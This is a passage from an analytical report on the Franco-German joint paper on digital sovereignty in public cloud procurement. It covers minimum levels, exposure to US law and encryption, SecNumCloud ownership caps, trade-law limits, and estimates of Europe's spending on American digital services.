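The invented example supports Fermigier's point about the arithmetic. Service A wins under equal weights because its strength in research and economic value makes up for its weakness in law. But his own example of S3NS points to a second cause, the level of the minimum requirement. S3NS belongs to a group that won a tender in which no economic score could have made up for failing the legal objective. The group qualified because the Commission had set the minimum at SEAL-2, which by definition tolerates indirect control from outside the EU. A higher minimum would therefore have kept S3NS out, but abolishing compensation would not have.

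The two governments say they chose a flexible approach to keep requirements proportionate, save money and administrative work, and leave room for innovation. Their wish for continued access to state-of-the-art technology also supports this approach. Gaia-X, a European association that develops common rules for cloud and data services, welcomed the fact that the governments take the sensitivity of each use into account.

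The risk-based approach already sets lower requirements for a library's website than for a police database, so proportionality can be achieved without compensation. If a buyer decides that a police database needs protection against foreign courts, the provider's jobs in Europe do not seem to reduce that need. Access to the best technology is a stronger argument for compensation. A university hospital might want an AI model that only an American company offers, and a strict minimum for ownership would prevent it from buying that model. But such access can end overnight, as Europeans found out with Anthropic's models a week before the ministers presented their paper.

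The text probably also omits thresholds because they would have forced France and Germany to decide whether services like S3NS, or Amazon's separate cloud in Germany, are sovereign enough. Neither government would put this reason in writing, but without numbers they could sign the text while disagreeing about those services.

### Minimum levels and what they cost

A pass-or-fail label would be the simplest answer to the objection. CISPE has since introduced two, one for sovereign services and one for "resilient" services, which contain non-sovereign elements but leave the customer in control through encryption, backups and the ability to switch. Providers have declared more than 40 services under the scheme, according to ITPro's *New framework allows EU firms to check if 'sovereign' cloud services are truly sovereign*. A label is easy to understand, but it doesn't show buyers how two services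 that both carry it differ. By adding a second label for services that miss the first, CISPE has also in effect gone back to levels.

Minimum levels that rise with the criticality of the use would serve the two governments better. They would be most useful for enforcement, data protection and substitutability, the dimensions that deal directly with foreign access, a sudden cut-off and lock-in. Above the minimum, strengths could still offset weaknesses. For a library website, the minimum might be 1, and Service A would win the contract with its 3.17 points. For patient records, it might be 3, and only Service B would qualify. A minimum makes little sense for skills or economic value, where a weakness harms Europe's industry but does not expose the customer's files.

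Minimum levels would not contradict the joint paper, which says strengths can compensate for deficits only "depending on the context". A ministry could decide that they can't in a critical use. But a ministry that would rather buy the cheaper American service could cite the same wording to argue that they can, so the minimum levels would have to be in a law or in binding purchasing rules.

A higher minimum level leaves fewer suppliers to choose from. If the Commission had made SEAL-3 the general minimum, it would have had three winners instead of four and lost the one that works with Google's technology. That seems acceptable for ordinary computing power and storage. By the Commission's own account, Europe's dependence on foreign chips would have made SEAL-4 impossible to meet. For specialised services such as advanced AI, there may be no qualifying suppliers even at a lower level. In praising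 the winners, the Commission said that European providers are "closing the gap", which implies that a gap remains.

Companies would feel this most if the levels spread from public purchasing to private contracts. According to figures Bitkom cites, 78% of German companies worry about depending on a few non-European providers, but companies are generally unwilling to accept worse performance, fewer functions or higher costs to reduce that dependence. Bitkom, whose members include almost all the global technology companies, warns against criteria that exclude providers unintentionally. But it also recommends combining "clear minimum requirements" with an assessment for each use, and reserving the higher levels for clearly defined security-critical areas. The dispute between Bitkom and Fermigier is thus more about how high the minimum levels should be and how many uses should count as critical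 than about whether to have minimum levels.

Someone also has to check the bidders. The Commission could examine 43 answers and trace the subcontractors behind them, but a town with two IT employees cannot. Bitkom proposes ready-made assessment schemes for typical uses and wants buyers to be able to reuse existing certificates and earlier assessments. This would spare the town most of the work if an authority it trusts has done the first assessment and updates it when a provider's owner changes. CADA would sort cloud services into four levels for the whole EU.

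## Ownership, jurisdiction and access to data

Two of the six dimensions deal with foreign states' power over a provider. Under "capability to implement and enforce", the two governments list seven measures meant to let European users insist on their own conditions. The most debated concerns the seat of the top-holding company. Others concern compliance with EU law, disclosure of owners and dependencies, and limits on foreign access to data. "Protection of data", the shortest dimension, has two sentences and is the only one without a list of criteria. Both dimensions are mainly a response to American law, although the ministers mention neither the United States nor any of its statutes.

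### How an American order reaches data in Europe

The CLOUD Act, a US law of 23 March 2018, lets American authorities demand data from companies under American jurisdiction even when the companies store it abroad, as the French news site ActuIA explains. The legal test is whether the company has "possession, custody, or control" of the data. Suppose prosecutors in Virginia want the mailbox of an engineer in Lyon, which Microsoft stores in a data centre near Paris. The procedure is roughly as follows:

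1. The prosecutors ask an American judge for a warrant. To get the contents of the mailbox, they must show probable cause that it holds evidence of a specific crime. Subscriber details and connection records are easier to obtain.
2. They serve the warrant on Microsoft in the United States. No French judge or ministry takes part, whereas under a traditional treaty on legal assistance the request would go to the French authorities.
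3. Microsoft's lawyers examine the warrant and can contest it in an American court, for example because it is too broad or because obeying it would break French law. The court may then weigh the interests of the two states against each other, a principle called comity.
4. If Microsoft loses, its staff copy the mailbox and hand it over. Nobody has to travel to Paris, because administrators work remotely.
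5. Microsoft tells the engineer's employer only if the American authorities allow it.

Microsoft France testified under oath on 10 June 2025 before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The Sénat's *Convocation* (2025) lists Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, and Pierre Lagarde, its technical director for the public sector, as witnesses. The senators asked Carniaux whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without explicit French authorisation. He answered, "No, I can't guarantee that", in the translation of it-daily's *Microsoft*, and added that such a transfer had never happened. According to heise online's *Not sovereign*, he explained that Microsoft can refuse only requests that are formally unfounded and has to comply if a request is correct.

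Eleven months later, the National Assembly's inquiry into digital dependencies questioned representatives of all three hyperscalers under oath (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Chatelain, the rapporteur, asked whether they had to hand over French data once a judge had confirmed the order. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, replied that Microsoft contests such orders in court, that it had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that there had been one case involving a private company in the past three years. Arnaud David of Amazon Web Services (AWS) called the question hypothetical, since AWS had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. Only Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said plainly that his company cooperates with American, German and French judges. Chatelain interpreted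 the other two representatives' failure to answer yes or no as a yes.

Such disclosures therefore seem to be rare in criminal cases. Much less is known about disclosures to intelligence agencies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies demand data on foreigners abroad without an individual warrant, and the companies have to keep the orders secret. Geraud de Lescazes said that Google may publish only ranges, such as 0 to 500. The inquiry's chair, Philippe Latombe, doubted that any company could give exact figures when some orders are secret, but David maintained that AWS's figure of zero covers every type of request. A French ministry cannot check either statement, so it has to base its decision on what a provider could be forced to do.

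### What customer-held keys prevent

The companies' better argument was technical. De Bilbao testified that Microsoft cannot supply data when the customer keeps the encryption keys in its own vault. Encryption makes a file unreadable without the key. If a hospital creates the key itself and keeps it outside the provider's systems, a provider under court order can hand over only unreadable data.

Some customers "manage" their encryption keys in a service that the cloud provider runs, so the provider may be able to use them. David mentioned keys managed by AWS services as well as keys stored with outside firms such as Thales. Storing keys with an outside firm keeps them out of AWS's control, so buyers should ask for this.

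Even then, the protection is complete only for data that the provider never has to read, such as a backup archive. Most cloud services have to process the data, which normally means decrypting it in the machine's memory, for example to search a mailbox, run a payroll or let an AI model summarise a medical file. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by isolating the data in a protected part of the processor that the provider's administrators cannot read. AWS uses its Nitro system for a similar purpose, and its representative Julien Lépine told the inquiry that no AWS operator can access customers' data. Customers then rely on hardware and software that the American company specifies and updates.

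Encrypting the content also does not hide who logs in, when and from where, and it is no help against a shutdown.

### The Commission's task under "protection of data"

The ministers call on the Commission to define "highest protection standards for the most sensitive data". These should include safeguards against cyberattacks and the effects of non-EU extraterritorial laws, and "mandatory usage of privacy-enhancing technologies". These technologies let people use data while revealing less of it. Examples include confidential computing, replacing names with pseudonyms, and computing directly on encrypted data, though the last is still too slow for most everyday work.

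The text is non-binding despite the word "mandatory", so nobody has to use privacy-enhancing technologies until the Commission acts. The ministers also don't specify which technologies they mean or which data are the most sensitive. This matters because the technologies differ greatly in strength. A health insurer that replaces patients' names with numbers is using a privacy-enhancing technology, but its cloud provider can still read every diagnosis and often work out whose it is.

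In a related criterion, listed under enforcement, the two governments want a "legal and technical restriction" of foreign access to data, but only of access "critical to sovereignty". A warrant for one fraud suspect's mailbox would probably not count as critical, whereas access to a whole country's tax records would. The ministers do not say who would decide the cases in between.

The legal half of the restriction partly exists already. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to disclose personal data is in principle enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. De Bilbao told the inquiry that Microsoft's contracts with European customers commit it to respecting EU law without exception. If an American court orders disclosure over Microsoft's objections, the company may have to break either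 that commitment or American law. The same conflict makes the criterion on compliance with EU law hard to verify. Every provider will claim to meet it, and a buyer learns whether the claim is true only when the provider receives a foreign order.

The ministers also want access for their own investigators. Another criterion is having the legal and technical means to prosecute cybercriminals and state-sponsored attackers. Strong encryption makes this harder, because if the FBI can't read data without the customer's key, neither can the French police. The police can ask the customer for the key, but that is unlikely to help when the customer is the suspect.

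### Headquarters and ownership caps

A buyer can check the headquarters criterion in a company register within minutes, which is useful for a small town. But the location of the top-holding company's headquarters does not show who owns its shares. The ministers therefore add "transparency regarding percentage of ownership share including subcontractor chains". They set no limit on foreign ownership, so a provider with 80% American ownership meets this criterion if it discloses that share. The criterion on dependencies also requires a provider to disclose its economic, legal and technical dependence on third countries, as far as trade secrets allow, but does not limit that dependence.

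France has for years limited foreign ownership of cloud providers that seek SecNumCloud, a security qualification that the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, grants to individual cloud services. Version 3.2 of the rules, ANSSI's *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), requires the provider to have its registered office, central administration and main establishment in an EU member state. A single non-EU company may hold at most 24% of the capital or voting rights, directly or indirectly, and all non-EU companies together may hold at most 39%. They also may not have a contractual veto or the right to appoint most of the board. The table applies both tests to invented companies.

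| Ownership of the provider | Headquarters criterion | SecNumCloud caps |
|---|---|---|
| French parent, two American funds with 19% each | Met | Met (38% in total) |
| French parent, one American fund with 30% | Met | Not met (over 24%) |
| French parent, three American funds with 20% each | Probably met | Not met (60% in total) |
| Swiss parent with 100% | Met only if Switzerland is a trusted partner | Not met |
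| American parent with 100% | Met only if the United States is a trusted partner | Not met |

In the third case the answer is only "probably", because the ministers do not define "top-holding company". As long as the three funds act separately, the French parent is the top-holding company. If they pooled their 60% in a joint Delaware company, nothing would change in Paris, but the Delaware company would arguably become the top-holding company.

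When applying the French caps to shares traded on a regulated market, ANSSI counts only shareholders who must declare their stakes under French law, a requirement that begins at 5%. Thousands of small American investors could therefore together own more than 39% of a listed provider without breaking the rule. This gap seems reasonable, since scattered shareholders could hardly force a company to give access to its data.

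Besides meeting the ownership criteria, providers must store and process customers' data in the EU and administer the service from there, though they may offer customer support from elsewhere under European supervision. Suppliers from outside the EU, or controlled by a non-EU company, must have no technical means of obtaining the data. ANSSI explicitly includes technical data such as user identities and logs, which often remain exposed even when customers hold the encryption keys. Unless the supplier is itself qualified, the provider must also be able to keep the service running with its own skills or with help available from at least two other companies.

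Boero (2026) reports in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu made the SecNumCloud qualification compulsory in August 2026, two months after the joint paper, for private clouds that host the French state's most sensitive data. France therefore has a binding rule for this data that is much stricter than the text it signed with Germany.

### A French provider, licensed American software and an American subsidiary

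The French provider OVHcloud obtained the SecNumCloud qualification for its new public cloud ten days after Lecornu's order took effect (Boero, 2026, *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud*).

Bleu and S3NS belong to French companies but run American software. According to Orange Business, the corporate services arm of the French telecoms group Orange, Bleu is owned by Orange and the IT consultancy Capgemini and aims to offer Microsoft services in a "trusted cloud". De Bilbao testified that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Bleu's services are physically separate from Microsoft's public cloud. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology. Google has an observer's seat at S3NS, without a vote or a veto.

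The third kind of provider is a European subsidiary of an American group. One example is the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon owns. It launched in January 2026 with more than 100 services. Lépine told the inquiry that it is physically and operationally separate from the rest of AWS, that only European staff handle daily operations, and that it could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world.

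| Criterion | OVHcloud | Bleu and S3NS | AWS European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat of the top-holding company | Met | Met | Met only if the United States is a trusted partner |
| Compliance with EU law | Met | Met | Met until an American order conflicts with it |
| Disclosure of owners | Can be met | Can be met | Can be met |
| Disclosure of dependencies | Mainly foreign hardware | Also American software and updates | Also the parent company itself |
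| Limits on foreign access to data | Largely met | Largely met if the American supplier has no access | Depends on technology such as customer-held keys |
| Highest protection standards | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |
| Privacy-enhancing technologies | Depends on the service | Depends on the service | Depends on the service |

Even OVHcloud gets only a cautious "largely met" because the CLOUD Act applies to companies under American jurisdiction, which can include European companies with business in the United States. European headquarters reduce this risk, since an American court would probably find it harder to obtain data in France when a French parent company controls it than when an American one does.

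Fermigier objects that compensation lets services such as Bleu and S3NS pass as sovereign. On ownership, however, they have nothing to compensate for, because the companies at the top of their ownership chains are French. Fermigier praises the headquarters criterion, under which S3NS qualifies, as exactly the wording that his association and its European partners have been defending.

S3NS also passes the stricter French test. ANSSI granted it a SecNumCloud qualification, which lasts three years, on 17 December 2025 (Thales, *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*). S3NS has access to Google's source code, so its engineers can audit the software. In one such qualification decision, ANSSI (2025) certified that the service in question offers protection from non-European law. Such protection is plausible for the data S3NS holds, since Google cannot access it and so cannot hand it over. But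 S3NS cannot write Google's updates itself. If the US government forbade Google to supply them, the service could continue for a while but would gradually become outdated and less secure. The French and German governments ask such a provider to disclose this dependence, but they do not say how much is acceptable.

Bleu has taken longer, becoming generally available in October 2026 with several dozen services, according to *Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026). Days earlier, LeMagIT's *Cloud de confiance* (2026) still referred to the "future" trusted cloud. Orange, one of Bleu's owners, is an example of how a careful customer might use it. Orange Business examined more than 400 of its own applications and decided to move 70% of its IT infrastructure to Bleu, which had passed the first milestone of the SecNumCloud qualification, Converge Digest reports. The most sensitive applications stay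 on Cloud Avenue, Orange's own private cloud.

A buyer's view of the American subsidiary depends on how much weight the buyer gives to technology. If Lépine's description of the AWS cloud is accurate, an accidental or foreign-run intervention is unlikely. The description does not settle whether an American court could order Amazon to instruct its European subsidiary, or whether the European staff would refuse. Microsoft has met the same objection. When it and the French AI company Mistral announced a "sovereign" AI offer in July 2026, Belfiore (2026) pointed out in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that the word has a precise legal definition in France, which the offer does not meet. Ducellier (2026) judged in *Microsoft intègre l'IA dans Azure en local* that Microsoft's software for customers' own premises improves resilience but does not resolve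 the exposure to American law.

The AWS cloud fails SecNumCloud's requirements because of its owner, but it might qualify under the joint paper as the product of a trusted international partner.

### Who counts as a trusted partner

The ministers expect trusted partners to respect human rights, democracy, the rule of law and basic data protection, but they do not say who should judge this or how. The European Commission is the most plausible candidate, because it already decides under the GDPR whether a foreign country protects personal data adequately. Leaving the decision to individual buyers would require even a small town's purchasing office to assess democracy in countries such as the United States. If member states decided separately, there could be 27 different lists, and a provider trusted in Ireland might not be trusted in France.

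Neither the German nor the French government is likely to declare in writing that the United States falls short on the first three qualities. On data protection, American companies can cite a European Commission decision of July 2023, which found that those joining a transatlantic framework provide adequate protection. The obstacle is that partners must also meet Europe's own sovereignty requirements, which include restricting extraterritorial access to data. The US CLOUD Act provides for such access.

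The EU's own law weakens the argument that a state cannot be a trusted partner if it reaches across borders for data in criminal cases. As de Bilbao reminded the inquiry, the EU adopted a regulation on electronic evidence in 2023. It lets an authority in one member state order a cloud provider to produce data wherever the data is stored, so the EU would not meet that standard itself.

Recent American conduct is a better reason for doubt. The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitale Außenpolitik* (2026), a commentary from the political foundation close to the German Greens, collects several cases, including the suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models in June 2026, which the US Department of Commerce justified on grounds of national security. It also cites a Reuters report that American negotiators threatened in 2025 to restrict Ukraine's access to the satellite internet service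 Starlink during talks about raw materials. Chatelain had noted at the hearing that Washington uses legal tools made for fighting terrorism to sanction judges of the International Criminal Court. These cases concern a government's willingness to use technology as leverage, rather than the quality of American courts or data protection. The ministers' list of qualities does not include that willingness.

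The United States could still qualify as a partner state for some purposes. The headquarters criterion admits partner states "under certain risk-based conditions", so a buyer might accept an American provider for a museum's ticket shop but refuse it for a police database. The ministers want to keep access to state-of-the-art technology, most of which is American, which suggests they do not mean to exclude the United States. Other candidates, such as Japan, Canada or Switzerland, would raise fewer objections but have no hyperscalers.

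A buyer can also lose trust in a partner during a contract, and ANSSI's rules for this situation would be worth copying. A qualified provider must inform customers within a month of any legal, organisational or technical change that could affect its protection from non-European law, and customers can leave without penalty if the service loses its qualification. A similar clause for trusted partners would let buyers react when a foreign government changes its policy.

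### The limits of trade law

Trade rules limit how far public buyers can prefer European companies. The EU and the United States belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO) Government Procurement Agreement, whose members open many of their public contracts to one another's suppliers. The agreement applies to listed authorities and listed services above certain contract values. The EU's list includes computer services, which probably covers most cloud contracts.

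The agreement requires a buyer to treat suppliers from other members at least as favourably as domestic ones. It also forbids treating one locally established supplier worse than another because of its degree of foreign affiliation or ownership. Suppose the German provider STACKIT and Amazon's German subsidiary both bid for a German ministry's large cloud contract. If the ministry rejects Amazon solely because its top-holding company is in Seattle, it does almost exactly what this rule prohibits. Applying the criterion to a Chinese bidder would raise no such problem, because China has not joined the agreement.

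The agreement allows exceptions, above all for purchases indispensable for national security or defence. But the two governments have excluded defence and national security from their paper, so a buyer who relies on the paper can hardly invoke this exception as well. That leaves an exception for measures necessary to protect public order or safety, provided they are not a disguised restriction on trade. A ministry could make a good case for applying it to police records or the control of a power grid, but would struggle to justify it for an ordinary office system.

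The ministers anticipated the conflict and made the whole enforcement dimension subject to the EU's trade commitments, "especially free trade agreements". Under the joint paper's own terms, the headquarters criterion therefore yields to those commitments in any covered contract where no exception applies. The July 2025 trade deal between the EU and the United States does not add to the problem because, as Agence Europe notes, it does not cover digital services.

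It would be safer for buyers to specify the result they want. A ministry could require that no authority outside the EU be able to compel disclosure of its data, and let every bidder prove that it meets this requirement. Amazon would have to show that its encryption or corporate structure does so. American companies might still challenge the rule as disguised discrimination, but the ministry could at least explain how it relates to the contract. Ownership caps are easier to challenge. In 2021 the software industry association BSA warned ANSSI that some of the planned SecNumCloud requirements raised serious questions about the trade commitments of France and the EU. ANSSI adopted the 24% and 39% caps the following March. CADA also has ownership rules, which will have to be compatible with the EU's trade commitments.

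### The dispute over country of origin

eco, which opposes blanket rules on country of origin, wants buyers to examine instead whether a provider meets specific requirements for security, data protection and transparency, and whether customers have genuine options to switch. BSA had argued in a similar way that the manner of protecting data matters more for security than the place of storage. There is a good deal to this. A European provider with careless administrators is a greater danger to a hospital than a well-run American one, and the seat of a company reveals nothing about its backups.

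Supporters of a European preference reply that some requirements depend on ownership. Their best evidence is Carniaux's testimony. Microsoft could not give the guarantee because a valid American order binds it, not because of poor technology or careless staff, and no audit of its data centres would change that. For this reason Fermigier welcomes the headquarters criterion as the first endorsement of a European preference by both governments and hopes it will set a precedent, but he says the exception for trusted partner states still needs a precise definition.

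The history of S3NS also supports this side. Geraud de Lescazes told the inquiry that France's 2021 cloud policy, which gave priority to SecNumCloud, convinced Google that it could no longer compete for sensitive data under its own name. He said the qualification is closed "by construction" to an American company. Google then gave its technology to a company that Thales controls. Without the ownership rule, it would have had little reason to give up control. But the process took five years, and at the time of the hearing the qualification covered about thirty services and no ready-made applications such as office suites.

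For sensitive data, supporters of an ownership rule have the stronger case, at least when the provider must process the data in readable form. For archives and backups, encryption with customer-held keys can replace the rule, and eco's approach gives buyers more choice without obviously weakening security. For a library's website, a rule on headquarters protects almost nothing, so the case for one has to rest on jobs and investment in Europe.

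## Skills, research and economic value in Europe

Two of the six dimensions deal with jobs and investment. "Capability to design, deploy and use technologies" has eight criteria on research, skills and finance, and "economic value creation" has four indicators of how much a digital service contributes to the EU economy. These two dimensions contain most of the proactive aims, but a public buyer can apply only some of the criteria to a product.

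### What a buyer can check

Only some of the criteria help a buyer choose between suppliers. For example, a city comparing two payroll systems can find out where each supplier's programmers work, but the amount of venture capital available in Europe is the same for both. The table sorts the criteria by what they describe.

| What the criterion describes | Criteria and indicators | Who can improve the result |
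|---|---|---|
| A product and its supplier | Location of research, core development and critical support; location of staff; place of operational control; reliance on European technology suppliers; users' ability to help develop the product | The supplier |
| The buyer | Enough skilled people to buy, develop and run digital systems; a say for users and workers' representatives when new technology arrives | The authority or company |
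| Europe as a whole | A leading scientific ecosystem; research funding and cooperation; industrial demand; venture capital; expertise in standards bodies; citizens' digital literacy | Governments, the EU and investors |

Almost all the product indicators come from the economic dimension. The skills dimension is mostly a programme for governments, and scoring suppliers on it would be a mistake.

Skills can matter more than the choice of supplier. In her summary of the French parliamentary inquiry that ended in July 2026, Cyrielle Chatelain presents the Gendarmerie as a model. This police force began moving to open-source software, including operating systems, in the early 2000s, and now has Microsoft Office on fewer than 2% of its workstations. Most other French administrations still depend on Microsoft for operating systems and office software. They could have installed the same free software,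 so skills and persistence probably explain the difference. Chatelain also complains that the state has weakened itself by outsourcing its digital expertise.

### The European share of an invented service

The two governments want to measure "the share of value added generated within the EU". Value added is a company's sales minus what it pays other companies for inputs, and most of it becomes wages and profit. The joint paper contains no formula for the European share, and the indicators can give very different results for the same service.

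In an example with invented numbers, an American company earns €100 million a year from a cloud service for managing documents. It spends €40 million on servers, licences and electricity and €40 million on wages, and keeps €20 million as profit. Of its 500 employees, 400 work in the EU, mostly in sales, support and operations. Only 15 of the 100 engineers who write the software are in the EU. European staff earn €24 million of the wages, and European suppliers receive €10 million of the spending on servers, licences and electricity.

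| Measure | EU part | Total | European share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 400 | 500 | 80% |
| Spending on suppliers | €10 million | €40 million | 25% |
| Research engineers | 15 | 100 | 15% |
| Value added, profit booked in the United States | €34 million | €100 million | 34% |
| Value added, profit booked in Ireland | €54 million | €100 million | 54% |

The two value-added rows include European wages and payments to European suppliers, and the last row also includes the profit. This favours the company because it assumes that everything European suppliers sell is made in Europe. A German dealer who resells American servers would count as a European supplier, even though most of the money goes to the United States.

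The company would advertise its 80%, and a competitor would point to the 15%. Which number matters depends on the aim. A minister who wants jobs will look at staff, but a buyer worried about a cut-off should look at research, since 15 engineers could hardly maintain the software without the other 85. The last two rows differ only in bookkeeping. If the company transfers its software rights to an Irish subsidiary, the European share rises by 20 percentage points even if no engineers move.

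Operational control cannot be expressed as a percentage. If administrators in Seattle can install an update or lock an account without a European colleague's approval, control is in Seattle, regardless of how many people work in Europe.

To use the indicators in a tender, a buyer would first have to decide whether the figures should cover the whole company or only the team behind the product, and whether to count employees or wages. It would also need rules on how to treat subcontractors and how many tiers of the supply chain bidders must disclose. The buyer should ask where engineers write the core code, rather than where they translate menus or adapt the product to local law. It also has to define "European". In the text that BMDS published, the two governments refer to value added within the EU in one sentence and within the "EU/EEA" in the next, so it is unclear whether a Norwegian supplier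 would count.

The two governments also set no minimum share. The only guidance is an example in which a service relies "predominantly" on European technology suppliers, which presumably means more than half. The location of research appears under two of the four indicators, so it could be counted twice. Bidders could submit an auditor's certificate so that a small authority doesn't have to do the checking itself. However, trade agreements limit how far the authority may reward a European location.

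### Where the €264 billion comes from

The same problems arise when economists try to measure the whole EU's dependence. The best-known figure, €264 billion a year, comes from Asterès' *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025). Cigref commissioned the study because it could find no official figure. Its managing director, d'Agrain, told the inquiry that Eurostat, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund did not know how much Europe spends on American digital services (Assemblée nationale). A French company that buys from an American group usually deals with a European subsidiary, so the purchase counts as trade within Europe. The revenue returns to the United States as profit, often through Ireland. According to the trade statistics, the EU exported $413 billion of computer services in 2022 and the United States only $47 billion.

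Asterès therefore interviewed the heads of IT at six large French companies and calculated in three steps:

1. Cloud services and software cost these companies about 2.2% of their turnover. Asterès assumed half that rate for small and medium-sized firms, which gave €66 billion for French companies. It then scaled this up by France's 16% share of EU economic output, to about €400 billion for the EU.
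2. According to the interviews, 83% of the spending goes to American companies, or about €330 billion.
3. Asterès estimated that 80% of the value of these purchases arises in the United States, which gives €264 billion.

The figure is therefore smaller than what European companies pay American suppliers, though people often use it to mean that amount. D'Agrain did so under oath when he equated the €264 billion with the 83% of purchases that go to American companies. He then added that 80% of this value arises in the United States, which deducts the same fifth twice.

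Six French companies are a narrow basis for an estimate covering 27 countries, and the study leaves out households and public bodies. Asterès calls the 80% its least certain number. It found the data too patchy to estimate how much American technology companies produce in France. It also warns that the location of these companies' staff is an unreliable guide to value added, because employees in the United States may serve customers all over the world. This warning applies equally to the Franco-German indicator on employee location.

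Asterès checked its €400 billion estimate of the European market against others, which range from €300 billion to €550 billion. Applying the same two percentages to that range gives about €200 billion to €365 billion. The order of magnitude is plausible, but €264 billion looks far more precise than it is.

Despite this, the figure is still used in political debate, and EuroStack wants it to become a "cornerstone" of the debate on competitiveness. The study does not support Fermigier's claim that Cigref's members pay most of it, since all French companies together, including non-members, account for only about €43 billion.

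A second Asterès study for Cigref, published on 28 May 2026, covers price increases and does not recalculate the total. The 54 IT managers surveyed reported that cloud and software costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year over three years, and by as much as 51% at contract renewal. CIO Platform Nederland's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) reports a projection for 2030 of €140 billion a year in extra costs and 1.4 million jobs not created. ActuIA's *Cigref* (2026) adds that 40% of the managers blamed lock-in and that 21% paid for AI functions they could not refuse.

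A month before publication, while the projections were still under review, d'Agrain had given the inquiry much lower figures, an average of €68 billion a year and 660,000 jobs. The size of the revision suggests that the results depend heavily on the assumptions, although part of the gap arises because an annual average is lower than the final year's amount. He also expected the €264 billion to pass €500 billion by about 2032 if prices kept rising. France has been preparing a digital sovereignty observatory, described in Vie publique's *Observatoire de la souveraineté numérique*, which may provide better data.

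### From public orders to larger companies

The first Asterès study projects 463,000 additional jobs in the EU if European producers take over 15% of the €264 billion by 2035. Fewer than half of these jobs would be in the digital industry itself. Models of this kind count the jobs that extra sales support, but do not account for whether the same engineers would otherwise have worked elsewhere. Asterès considers it unrealistic for Europe to dominate the market within the next few decades.

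The two governments hope that public purchasing can start such a shift through a "virtuous circle", in which public orders raise demand for sovereign services, European suppliers grow, and Europe becomes less dependent. The Commission has similar hopes for CADA, which contains award criteria and a 25% objective for small firms. The law firm Eubelius (2026) counts CADA among several recent EU proposals that use public procurement in this way.

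French cloud purchasing is good evidence that a government can steer its own orders. According to Chatelain, public cloud orders through the purchasing body Ugap rose from €20 million in 2022 to €84 million in 2025. Providers with the SecNumCloud security qualification received 49.7% of what central government ordered that year. The national health data platform, which had used Microsoft's cloud, chose the French provider Scaleway after a tender.

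Public spending on software from non-European suppliers is tiny compared with private spending. In her chapter on wasted public money, Chatelain estimates that €1.5 billion a year of software spending benefits suppliers from outside Europe, and considers €1 billion of it replaceable today. By Asterès' estimate, French companies spend €54 billion a year with American suppliers, so the full €1.5 billion is equivalent to less than 3% of that. Since the joint paper does not bind private buyers, the two governments are relying on public purchasing to change the much larger private market.

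Not all public demand reaches European suppliers either. Many French ministries prefer to host their data themselves, and the tax administration and the interior ministry have built their own clouds. That meets the criterion on skills but brings no revenue to a company like OVHcloud. Other public bodies buy from American suppliers. The employment agency France Travail spent 83% of its cloud budget on three of them in 2025. CADA might not change this much. The analyst Dario Maisto, quoted on longform.social, says its two lowest levels could be open to hyperscalers, and the Commission expects those levels to cover 90% of existing public-sector workloads.

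An American technology lobby claims that European sovereignty measures could cost governments and companies up to €115 billion over ten years, according to *Les Big Tech américains avertissent l'Europe*. The European Commission, however, expects the benefits of its own proposal to outweigh the costs. Both have an interest in how the costs are judged. If a European service costs a public authority 20% more and its budget stays the same, it has to cut other spending.

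It is harder to show that public orders make suppliers grow. A member of EuroStack told the French inquiry that European companies have the skills but are too small to meet buyers' expectations (Assemblée nationale). A long public contract could help them grow by providing steady income and a well-known customer they can cite to banks and other buyers. Chatelain names public orders, a unified home market and venture capital as the three things that financed American technology companies. A European company that has only public orders may win a contract and then sell itself to an American investor to pay for its expansion. That risk is the best argument for including venture capital and protection against foreign takeovers in the joint paper, even though no buyer can score them.

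The small size of the contracts is also a problem. The Commission's sovereign cloud tender is worth at most €30 million a year, shared among four winners, while ActuIA puts the planned 2026 investments of five large American companies at over $600 billion. Fermigier sees another weakness in how authorities divide their contracts. A ministry that adopts open-source software often signs one large contract with an IT services company to install and adapt it, and little of the money may reach its developers. He wants separate contracts for the developers and considers this the most decisive measure for the European open-source industry, but the two governments do not mention it.

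Growth among European suppliers does not necessarily make Europe less dependent. The European cloud market has grown sixfold since 2017, to €61 billion in 2024, according to the Institut de l'Entreprise (2026). European providers therefore roughly tripled their sales, from about €3 billion to €9 billion, even though their market share halved. The Commission now wants to bring their share back to 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. To reach that target, European providers would have to outgrow the market by eight to ten percentage points every year. Public orders for services that handle sensitive data can probably keep several of them in business, but growing that fast would require private customers.

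Larger European providers would also buy more foreign chips. Aline Blankertz (2026), of the SINE Foundation, argues in a commentary for Tagesspiegel Background that the EU's sovereignty plans deepen dependence. She points out that Nvidia and Microsoft have made sovereignty a strategy for selling more chips and data centres in Europe.

European ownership would not protect customers from rising prices. Asterès attributes the increases to lock-in, whatever the supplier's nationality, so a European champion could charge just as much. The profits would stay in Europe, but a hospital that cannot afford to move its records would still have to pay the higher prices.

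## Replaceable systems and resilient infrastructure

The fifth dimension of the joint paper is substitutability and interoperability. In the text that BMDS published, the two governments want systems that "enable a change of provider and technology within reasonable time and financial expenditure". They do not say how much time or money would be reasonable. The sixth dimension, infrastructure resilience, covers the data centres, chips, electricity, networks and satellites that any replacement would need.

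### What makes a supplier replaceable

Suppose a city handles building permits with one supplier's software, which consists of an online form, a payment function and an archive of thirty years of plans. Each measure that the ministers list would remove a different obstacle to switching suppliers.

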